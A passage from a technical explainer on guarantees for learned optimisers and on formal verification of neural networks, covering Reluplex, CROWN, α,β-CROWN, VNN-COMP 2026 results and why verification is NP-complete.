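The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and β limits how fast the slope changes, like L in the classical bounds. The network's last operation keeps every entry of P between 0 and 2. This restriction alone gives a weak guarantee. If gᵢ is the slope in coordinate i, the limit on the slope's rate of change implies

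f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (1/β) Σ gᵢ² Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ/2).

No term in the sum can be negative, so no step can raise the objective, whatever the weights are. But a network could produce values of P so close to 0 or 2 that the steps make almost no progress.

Song and colleagues proved a stronger result about training for least-squares problems ½‖Mx − y‖² with more unknowns than independent equations, where the lowest value is zero. They initialised the last layer's weights to zero, which makes every entry of P equal to 1, so the untrained network is exactly gradient descent. The training loss is the objective after T steps, summed over the training problems. They proved that every training iteration multiplies this loss by at most a fixed factor below 1. Training therefore improves on gradient descent and, with enough iterations, brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

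The theorem requires a small learning rate, specially scaled initial weights, and a layer whose width grows with the number of training problems times the number of variables. The proof covers only the problems used in training. In the experiments, the trained rule improved on gradient descent's objective by up to 50%.

### Guarantees for most problems

Statistical guarantees do extend to new problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. Sambharya and Stellato count a run as a failure if the solution misses a chosen accuracy after a fixed number of steps, and bound how often this happens. For a classical algorithm, counting failures on a random sample is enough, as with the 1,000 delivery problems in the first section. A learned optimiser needs more care because its weights depend on the training problems, so it may fail less often on those than on new ones.

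Their method uses PAC-Bayes theory, in which training produces a probability distribution Q over weights instead of a single set. Before seeing any problems, one also fixes a reference distribution Q₀. Let r̂ be the average failure rate on N training problems and r the average failure rate on the whole distribution of problems. In a standard form of the theorem, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

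kl(r̂, r) ≤ [KL(Q, Q₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

Both kl and KL measure how different two distributions are. The more training has to change the weights to fit the problems, the larger KL(Q, Q₀) becomes and the weaker the guarantee. For example, with 10,000 training problems, a training failure rate of 1%, KL(Q, Q₀) = 100 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.0108, so the true failure rate is at most about 3.2%.

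Sambharya and Stellato train the optimiser to minimise the bound, which balances a low failure rate against staying close to Q₀. They applied this to learned methods for recovering signals, learned starting points for classical solvers, and networks that learn new tasks quickly. The guaranteed performance was better than the measured performance of the corresponding methods without learning. This is useful for someone who solves many similar problems.

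Learned heuristics for A* can have similar guarantees. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) proved in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** that the path A* returns costs at most δ more than an optimal path, where δ is now the largest amount by which the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost at any node on an optimal path.

The proof is the classical one with δ added to the bound. If C is the lowest cost, the open node on a cheapest path with the correct g has an f of at most C + δ, so A* would pick it before accepting any path that costs more than C + δ. In the earlier example, h(A) was 6 when the true remaining cost was 3, so the theorem allows the returned path to cost up to 3 more than the cheapest one. It actually cost 1 more.

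Futuhi and Sturtevant bound the expected value of the overestimate from a sample of problems, because nobody can measure it at every node of a large graph. For an unrestricted heuristic, the required sample grows roughly with the number of states, and a Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states. They obtain smaller bounds on the sample size by restricting the heuristic to a neural network of a given size, or by learning from a simplified puzzle.

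One simplified puzzle keeps only the corner pieces, which leaves about 88 million positions. Solving the corners never takes more moves than solving the whole cube, so the number of moves needed for the corners is an admissible heuristic. With a loss designed to discourage overestimates, the networks overestimated in only about one position in a million across the simplified puzzles, and the network for the corners reproduced the heuristic perfectly. Checking all 88 million positions can establish this. For the other networks, even one overestimate in a million invalidates the classical proof, although the new theorem still limits how far solutions can be from optimal if the overestimates are small.

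### Searches that always stop

The previous section described rules that a language model writes and that provably cannot run forever. Drexler and colleagues also let these rules mark points where the procedure may have to try several options and backtrack. They proved that if the rules pass the termination check, every path the search explores has length at most polynomial in the number of objects in the puzzle. The search therefore always stops, with either a plan or a report of failure.

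The search returns only valid plans, because it follows every action from the initial state to the goal. These plans may not be the shortest, and a failure to find a plan does not prove that none exists. Guaranteeing success on every solvable task would require a proof that the rules always keep the goal reachable. The researchers checked this property on individual training tasks, not for whole classes of puzzles.

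The learned rules found 1,709 plans on 1,890 test tasks, more than any of the three other planners compared. A search that eventually stops can still take too long to be useful. For example, if a path contains 20 choices with five options each, the search may have to try about 10¹⁴ combinations.

### What would still hold with random weights?

The guarantees for these systems come from a classical fallback or from a structure that people imposed on the network, so they would hold even with random weights in place of the trained ones. The safeguarded method would still converge, a Math-L2O step would still not raise the objective, and a Mesa layer would still solve its regression problems, although those problems would no longer have anything to do with predicting text. Training can still make such a system faster or more useful.

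The theorems about linear attention and Bellman–Ford would fail with random weights, so they are about what training produces. They hold in restricted settings, where researchers already knew which algorithm to look for and chose an architecture that could express it with few weights. The Sokoban network has neither advantage, because its designers did not build it around a known planning algorithm and nothing in its training penalises the many other ways of scoring well on the training levels.

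## How does formal verification of a neural network work?

Most guarantees in the previous section depended on a special architecture or a built-in classical algorithm. Formal verification requires neither, and it doesn't require knowing which algorithm the network has learned. It treats a trained network with fixed weights as one long formula and tries to prove a statement about its output for every input in a stated set.

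### Stating the property

A specification pairs a set X of inputs with a condition on the output, and proving it means proving that no input in X violates the condition. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) that verifiers search for such an input, called a counterexample. The verifier receives a description of what would count as a counterexample, and the answer "unsatisfiable" means that none exists, so the property holds.

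For local robustness, which the first section illustrated with a brightened photograph, X contains every input that differs from a correctly labelled input x₀ by at most δ in each coordinate (for a photograph, each pixel). The condition is that the network gives every input in X the same label as x₀.

A second kind of specification describes how a controller should behave. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB. Each network receives the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories, "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, and the lowest score wins. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties of these networks, including this one:

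- **Input set:** the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's is at least 960.
- **Output condition:** "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Verifiers usually turn such conditions into a question about a single number. For robustness, let f(x) be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. The network is robust against that rival if f(x) > 0 for every x in X. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe a tool that adds this subtraction to the network as a final layer. The verifier then looks for a lower bound on f over all of X, and a positive bound proves the property. Finding this bound takes most of the work, as it does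 in the classical proofs of optimality.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. It is true because the network computes the absolute value of x, which is at most 1 here. A verifier has to prove the property from the weights.

**Interval arithmetic** computes a range for each quantity in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is above 1.5, so the proof attempt fails. The sum could only reach 2 if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals don't record that both ReLU inputs depend on the same x.

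**Splitting** the inputs at x = 0 fixes this. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU returns 0 and the first returns at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first returns 0 and the second returns at most 1. In both cases y ≤ 1, so the property holds.

**Linear bounds** succeed without splitting. Between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two endpoints. Therefore

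relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When these are added, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1.

### Exact encodings

One family of methods describes the network exactly and passes the description to a general solver. The weighted sums are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs cause difficulty. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether the property holds. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general.

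Their program, Reluplex, is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. It extends the simplex method by giving each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function. Suppose we ask whether the small network above can output at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex first sets y to 0.5. To make the sum correct, it sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5, which no longer matches that ReLU's input of 0. It then raises the input to 0.5, which makes x = 0.5. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without considering any cases separately.

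Reluplex splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. For the head-on property above, it made 52,080 splits across 42 networks and nested them about 22 deep on average.

Another exact encoding uses mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Let a ReLU have input z and output p, and suppose that z is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a yes-or-no variable a and the constraints

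p ≥ z, p ≥ 0, p ≤ z − l(1 − a), p ≤ u·a, a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 1, the first and third constraints force p = z. If a = 0, the second and fourth force p = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. A solver can apply ordinary branch and bound. If it relaxes the problem by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, the maximum value of p is u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, this is the line (z + 1)/2 from the worked example.

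A ReLU needs no yes-or-no variable if its input z cannot change sign. Tjeng and colleagues call such a unit stable, and all others unstable. Tighter ranges for z let their program prove that more units are stable. It computes quick interval bounds first, then solves linear programmes only where a tighter range could help. On one network that reads handwritten digits, a robustness query took 3.5 seconds on average. When the program computed its ranges for all possible images instead of only those near the image being tested, the average rose to 58 seconds, not counting a one-off preparation of about an hour.

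### Reachable sets

A verifier can also compute a region that contains every possible output and check whether it overlaps the forbidden outputs. In the small network, the first and second ReLU outputs can be treated as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. As x runs from −1 to 1, the point moves down the vertical axis from (0, 1) to (0, 0), then along the horizontal axis to (1, 0). These two line segments are the exact reachable set. Interval arithmetic replaces them with the whole unit square, including the corner (1, 1), where the two outputs sum to 2.

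Zonotopes are a more precise choice. They write each quantity as a weighted sum of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1, so the connection between quantities is preserved. For the small network,

relu(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and relu(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4,

where e₁ and e₂ are unknowns between −1 and 1 that cover the error of each approximation. The x terms cancel in the sum, so y lies between 0 and 1. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list two tools that use zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT. Two others, NNV and nnenum, use star sets, which can represent the reachable set exactly by splitting it at unstable ReLUs. NNV first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a rough region, then a tighter one, and the exact set only if it has to.

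### Linear bounds and how to tune them

The linear method from the worked example extends to deep networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It places every unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

CROWN starts from the output f and works back towards the input. To keep a lower bound on f, it replaces a ReLU by its lower line if f depends on it with a positive coefficient, and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sum that feeds the ReLU and repeats these steps for each earlier layer. The result is a linear function of the input that is never above f. Its minimum over a box is easy to compute, because each coordinate can be set separately to the end of its range that makes the function smaller.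 Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Working back to the input preserves cancellations that interval arithmetic loses, and the losses compound with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds to save memory, the final bounds changed by up to about 6 in one digit-recognition network and by almost 800 in a deeper one.

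The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1 and still give a valid bound. The original CROWN sets α by a simple rule. *Fast and Complete* (2020) instead tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, which adjusts them step by step to raise the lower bound. Tuning can stop at any time, and the bound will still be valid.

### One query through α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual competition repeatedly, combines these methods with branch and bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe its core. To see each part at work, take a network with

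y = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1,

and the property y < 0.6. The output rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the property is true. The verifier has to show that

f(x) = 0.6 − relu(x) + 2·relu(x − 0.5)

is always positive. The lowest value of f is in fact 0.1.

1. **Compute intervals.** The ReLU inputs range from −1 to 1 and from −1.5 to 0.5, so both ReLUs are unstable. Interval arithmetic gives f ≥ 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4, which is not enough.
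2. **Apply linear bounds.** The first ReLU has a negative coefficient in f, so CROWN uses its upper line, (x + 1)/2. The second gets its lower line, α(x − 0.5). With α = 0, f ≥ 0.1 − x/2, which is −0.4 at x = 1.
3. **Tune α.** Gradient ascent raises α to 0.25. The x terms then cancel and f ≥ −0.15. No other slope gives a better bound.
4. **Split an unstable ReLU.** Suppose the verifier picks relu(x − 0.5). In the half where x ≥ 0.5, this ReLU equals x − 0.5, so f ≥ 1.5x − 0.9. Over the original box this falls to −2.4 at x = −1, but that point isn't in this half.
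5. **Tune β.** To take account of the split, the verifier subtracts β(x − 0.5) for some β ≥ 0. In this half the subtracted term is never negative, so the result is still a lower bound. With β = 1.5, x cancels and the bound rises to −0.15. The other half also reaches −0.15, so both need another split.
6. **Split the other ReLU.** This gives four cases in which f is exactly linear:

| Case | f | Bound without β | Bound with the best β |
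|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0.5 and x ≥ 0 | x − 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| x ≥ 0.5 and x < 0 | 2x − 0.4 | −2.4 | unlimited |
| x < 0.5 and x ≥ 0 | 0.6 − x | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| x < 0.5 and x < 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second case contains no inputs. The verifier detects this because it can raise the bound without limit by increasing the β values, which would be impossible if the case contained any inputs. The other bounds are positive, so the property is proved.

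The β values play the same role as the multipliers in the farmer's problem. Older verifiers solved a linear programme for each case. Wang and colleagues' method mostly uses matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once. On one set of image-classification queries, their method examined about 208,000 cases per query in an average of 118 seconds, while a verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 in 2,368 seconds.

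The choice of which ReLU to split also affects how many cases are needed. Splitting relu(x) first would have finished the example with two cases. If x ≥ 0, setting α = 0.5 gives f ≥ 0.1, and if x < 0, setting α = 0 gives f ≥ 0.6. On the image queries, Wang and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the ReLU. One used a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. The other computed actual bounds for a few promising candidates and needed less than half as many cases.

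Other improvements try to avoid splitting into cases altogether. The bound of −0.15 in step 3 was weak because the verifier relaxed each ReLU separately. For every x, relu(x) is at most relu(x − 0.5) + 0.5. Substituting this joint bound into f gives f ≥ 0.1 + relu(x − 0.5) ≥ 0.1, which proves the property without any splits. Computing such bounds for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for selected neurons. Their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than the original.

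A verifier can also store impossible combinations, such as an active relu(x − 0.5) with an inactive relu(x). *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses them in later queries about the same network. This is safe if the new query's input set lies inside the old one and its description of a bad output is at least as strict, because impossible combinations then remain impossible. Reusing them made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

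### Proved, counterexample or unknown

A verifier can prove a property, find a counterexample, or run out of time, and Katz and colleagues got all three results on ACAS Xu. They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tested it on. Another property required the network to advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left", but Reluplex found an input for which it advised something else. Reluplex ran out of time before it could prove or disprove a third property, that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

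A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved. CROWN is sound because its linear function is never above f, but in practice most tools calculate with rounded numbers, so this holds only up to rounding error. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property it supports. CROWN is incomplete because a negative lower bound could mean that a counterexample exists or just that the bound is loose. In the example above, the bound was −0.15 even though the property was true.

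Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with their β method is both sound and complete. It is sound because the cases together cover every input and each bound is valid. It is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs, so in the worst case the verifier can split all the unstable ones. f is then linear in each case, and the tuned bound is exact. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a verifier may still run out of time before reaching an answer, but a complete one will solve more problems if given longer. For every image in a test set of handwritten digits, their own verifier either found a counterexample, as it did for 4.38% of them, or proved that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, alters the label.

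Counterexamples are much easier to check than proofs, since anyone can run the network on the input and look at the output. So if two tools disagree, the competition requires the one reporting a violation to supply a valid counterexample. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero.

A counterexample may also reveal a mistake in the specification. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

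### Training networks that are easier to verify

How much a verifier can prove depends heavily on how the network was trained. Ideally, training for robustness would minimise the worst loss that any allowed change to an input can cause. Computing this exactly is as hard as verification, so researchers use approximations that lie on either side of it:

loss on an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from proved bounds.

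*Adversarial training* uses the left-hand side. It searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network to withstand it. The resulting networks resist similar attacks well, but they are hard to prove robust. Wang and colleagues tested one such network on 200 images of digits. CROWN alone proved robustness for 1% of them, and adding branch and bound raised this to 70.5%. The most any verifier could have proved was 76.5%, because attacks had succeeded on the rest. That network was small. De Palma reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) that verifiers fail to produce proofs in a reasonable time for adversarially trained networks in general.

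*Certified training* minimises the right-hand side, so the network learns weights for which the verifier's bounds are tight. Simple interval bounds work better for this than more precise ones. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness of interval bounds, which makes them easier for gradient descent to minimise.

Certified training lowers accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs. For example, the output of the network that computes the absolute value of x never exceeds 1, but its interval bound is 2, so certified training would penalise the network for an output it can never produce. Training therefore steers away from weights that rely on such cancellations, even where they would make the network more accurate.

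Newer methods mix the two losses. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a second network to match the teacher's predictions even on attacked images while keeping its own interval bounds tight. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised the share of test images both correctly classified and proved robust by up to 5.4 percentage points over copying the teacher's internal features, the approach De Palma introduced. These methods have narrowed the gap, but De Palma still describes the loss of ordinary accuracy as significant.

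## What can verifiers prove today, and what stops them at larger networks?

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Teams propose trained networks and properties to check, and the organisers run every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost. Each query pairs one network with one property and has a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. The latest round took place in Lisbon in July 2026, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

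### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools competed in 2026 on 24 regular benchmarks (sets of related queries) and six extended ones. The 2025 competition had seven ranked tools, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then CROWN with tuned slopes, but never splits into cases. It proved only 544 properties, so most of the competition's proofs need branch and bound or something similar.

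The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine benchmarks. The 2025 figures are from Kaulen and colleagues. "Inputs" is the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Queries | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
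| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
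| ViT (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

The queries were not all the same in both years, so small differences mean little, but progress over a longer period is obvious. When Katz and colleagues introduced the ACAS Xu properties in 2017, some queries took days and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN often needs about two seconds.

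The power-grid benchmark is the closest to learned optimisers. Its networks are optimisation proxies, which predict how to run a grid for a given demand. The verifier must prove that no small change in demand makes the prediction violate a physical constraint, such as the limit on a power line, by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved this for 62 of the 69 queries and found counterexamples to six. These proofs show that the predicted solutions are approximately feasible near particular demands, but they do not bound the cost of those solutions.

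### How the choice of queries affects the scores

A verifier's solved rate depends heavily on which queries the benchmark includes. The ViT benchmark excludes queries that a CROWN-like method could easily prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. This leaves only hard queries, so α,β-CROWN's solved rate of 61.5% understates how often it would succeed on ordinary images.

One new benchmark makes this effect measurable. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent form of certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It settled 95% of these 60,000 queries. He then built the benchmark from 60 of the queries, deliberately including many that were slow or unsolved. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 63% of those 60.

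Removing easy counterexamples also makes wrong answers harder to detect. A tool called ACT reported all 200 ViT properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because few of its queries have a counterexample that could refute a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

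Some entrants don't always aim for a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025, when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors in counterexamples, they counted 437 incorrect results from SobolBox.

### The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty

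The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026. The vision transformers have about 70,000 weights, and a large share of their queries remain unsolved.

Part of the reason is the size of the input set. Some VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel change, although others involve all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel barely affects the inputs of most ReLUs, so most of these inputs keep the same sign. The network then behaves almost like a single weighted sum, which a verifier can handle exactly regardless of how many weights it has.

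The transformers, by contrast, let all 3,072 input values change at once, though only by 1/255 of the full brightness range. Their attention layers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If two such quantities, q and k, each lie between −1 and 1, so does their product, but if q and k are always equal, the product can't be negative. A verifier that doesn't account for this relationship has to allow for outputs the network can't produce. The proposers had already made these transformers unusually simple, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and the models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

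The drone controller in the table has 275 weights, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. PyRAT and NNV also attempted them but only found counterexamples to some of the false properties.

It is even possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU simply returns z. The expression

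2 + relu(z − 2) − relu(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable, meaning their inputs can be either positive or negative. A program called ReluSplitter replaces stable units with unstable ones in this general way. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries in the benchmark made with it, while SuperSimple settled 43%. Verification difficulty is therefore partly a matter of how a function happens to be written as a network, and ordinary training gives no reason to choose a convenient form.

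### Networks in control loops

Many networks act repeatedly, and each action changes the next input. The Sokoban network, for example, changes the board with every move. A verifier then has to bound the result of many runs in a row, and any error in the bound for one step enlarges the input set for the next.

A car starts up to 1 metre either side of the centre of its lane. At each step, a network outputs a correction of half the car's position x, measured from the centre, so the new position is x − x/2. The true range halves every time, and after ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. An interval calculation that treats x and the correction as unrelated gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 metres after one step, and about −58 to 58 metres after ten.

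*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers a friendly competition for verifying such systems. Researchers applied four tools, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, to 12 benchmarks, according to the host workshop's collected papers, *ARCH26* (2026). The tools' proofs depend on a model of the physical system as well as on the network.

A verifier can sometimes avoid following the system step by step. The drone benchmark uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the drone is from its target state. If V falls at every step from every state in a region that the drone never leaves, the drone moves towards the target for as long as it flies. The verifier therefore only has to check a single step from every state in the region. This method has the same structure as the classical proofs of optimality. People supply a quantity that changes in a known direction, and a computer proves the required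 inequality about the trained network. But the benchmark replaces the drone's true equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so its proofs apply to that approximation.

### Memory and new architectures

α,β-CROWN normally keeps the network's weights and the matrices for its linear bounds on one graphics processor (GPU), so large networks can run out of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread this work over two. In one test, on a network whose first layer had about a billion weights, splitting both the weights and the bound matrices halved the peak memory on each GPU, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The price, as the previous section described, is much looser bounds in deeper networks.

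Their other method stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles one full matrix at a time. It reproduces the original bounds exactly and reduces peak memory on wide networks by 34% to 39%. They used it to complete a full proof for a CIFAR-100 network from the competition. They also found that once branch and bound begins, the adjustable slopes for individual neurons use most of the memory. Their methods split only the weights and bound matrices, so the main memory problem remains.

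Ladner and colleagues report that NNV3, the latest version of the verifier NNV, extends verification to graph networks, video classifiers and fairness properties, and can also allow for small changes in a network's weights. For large networks, NNV sometimes uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Why verification is NP-complete

The main obstacle is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which more memory and better software can't change in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved this by translating 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each with three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The task is to find values that satisfy every clause, and every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT.

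One version of the translation works as follows. Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and take the clause "a or b or not c". It fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A single ReLU can detect this:

relu(c − a − b)

equals 1 in that case and 0 in the seven others. Adding up one such unit per clause gives the number of clauses that fail.

The network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 could make all these units zero without giving a real solution. To rule this out, a second output adds up

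xᵢ − relu(2xᵢ − 1)

over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, each term is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the total is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1.

If a verifier proves that no input makes both outputs zero, it has proved that the 3-SAT problem has no solution, and any counterexample it finds is a solution. If a verifier could settle every such property in polynomial time, P would equal NP. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange repaired some flaws in the original NP-hardness proof and showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with just one layer.

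One input is enough to refute a false property of a ReLU network, but some true properties probably have no short, easily checked proof in any format. If every true property of every ReLU network had such a proof, NP would equal coNP, which few computer scientists believe.

### Activation patterns

In the tests by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, their method examined about 1,760 cases per second. At that rate, checking all 2ⁿ active/inactive combinations of n unstable ReLUs would take about ten minutes for n = 20, a week for n = 30, and 20 years for n = 40. Image classifiers can have thousands of unstable ReLUs.

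Verifiers succeed because they rarely need to check every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. A good bound can settle a huge group of cases at once, and many combinations can't occur. For example, in a network with two inputs and one layer of 1,000 ReLUs, each ReLU switches along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Those 1,000 lines divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. This helps explain why networks with few inputs are often easy to verify. One benchmark has two-input networks with up to 67 million weights, and five of the thirteen tools settled all of its queries.

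Some properties are also hard to verify because they cover many separate input sets. If an attacker may change any three pixels of a 28 × 28 image, there are about 80 million choices of pixels, and each gives a different input set. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied how much one proof can reduce the work of the next. Once the verifier has proved that every value in a box at some middle layer leads to the right label, it stores the box as a template. If the values it computes for a later input set all fall inside the box at that layer, it can stop there.

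If a box covers many queries, every ReLU that is unstable in any of them is also unstable in the box. When different queries make different ReLUs unstable, the box soon becomes too loose for the verifier to prove anything about it. Das and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that predicts when templates will help and skips them otherwise. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method. That saved seven hours over their tests, but the speedup is tiny compared with exponential growth.

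### Bounds that loosen with depth

Interval errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers, even without ReLUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, both outputs lie between −2 and 2. A second identical layer returns 2x₁ and 2x₂, which also lie between −2 and 2. But interval arithmetic treats the first layer's outputs as independent and gives a range from −4 to 4. After ten such layers, the true range is −32 to 32 and the interval range is −1,024 to 1,024.

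CROWN avoids this loss, but it still has to approximate every unstable ReLU. Das and colleagues explain that each approximation loses some precision and that the losses compound from layer to layer. Looser ranges also make more ReLUs in later layers appear unstable, which must then be approximated too.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues tested how far the best possible approximation could fix this. They considered methods that replace each ReLU separately with the smallest convex region containing its graph, which is a triangle for a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds these methods allow, and found that they were not much better than the bounds from existing fast methods. A large gap remained between what attacks could break and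 what the bounds could prove.

The α,β-CROWN example in the previous section has the same limit on a small scale. The lowest value of f was 0.1, but the best bound without splitting was −0.15. Describing each ReLU by a separate triangle allows x = 0.5 and relu(x) = 0.75 at the same time, which gives exactly −0.15. No choice of slopes can exclude that point, because it satisfies every constraint in that description.

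The barrier doesn't apply to methods that split the problem into cases or constrain several neurons together. α,β-CROWN does both, and so does the method of Shmuel and Katz when it runs inside a complete verifier. But each extra split or constraint takes time, so on a large network the verifier has to choose a few that matter most.

### Why hard problems can still have easy cases

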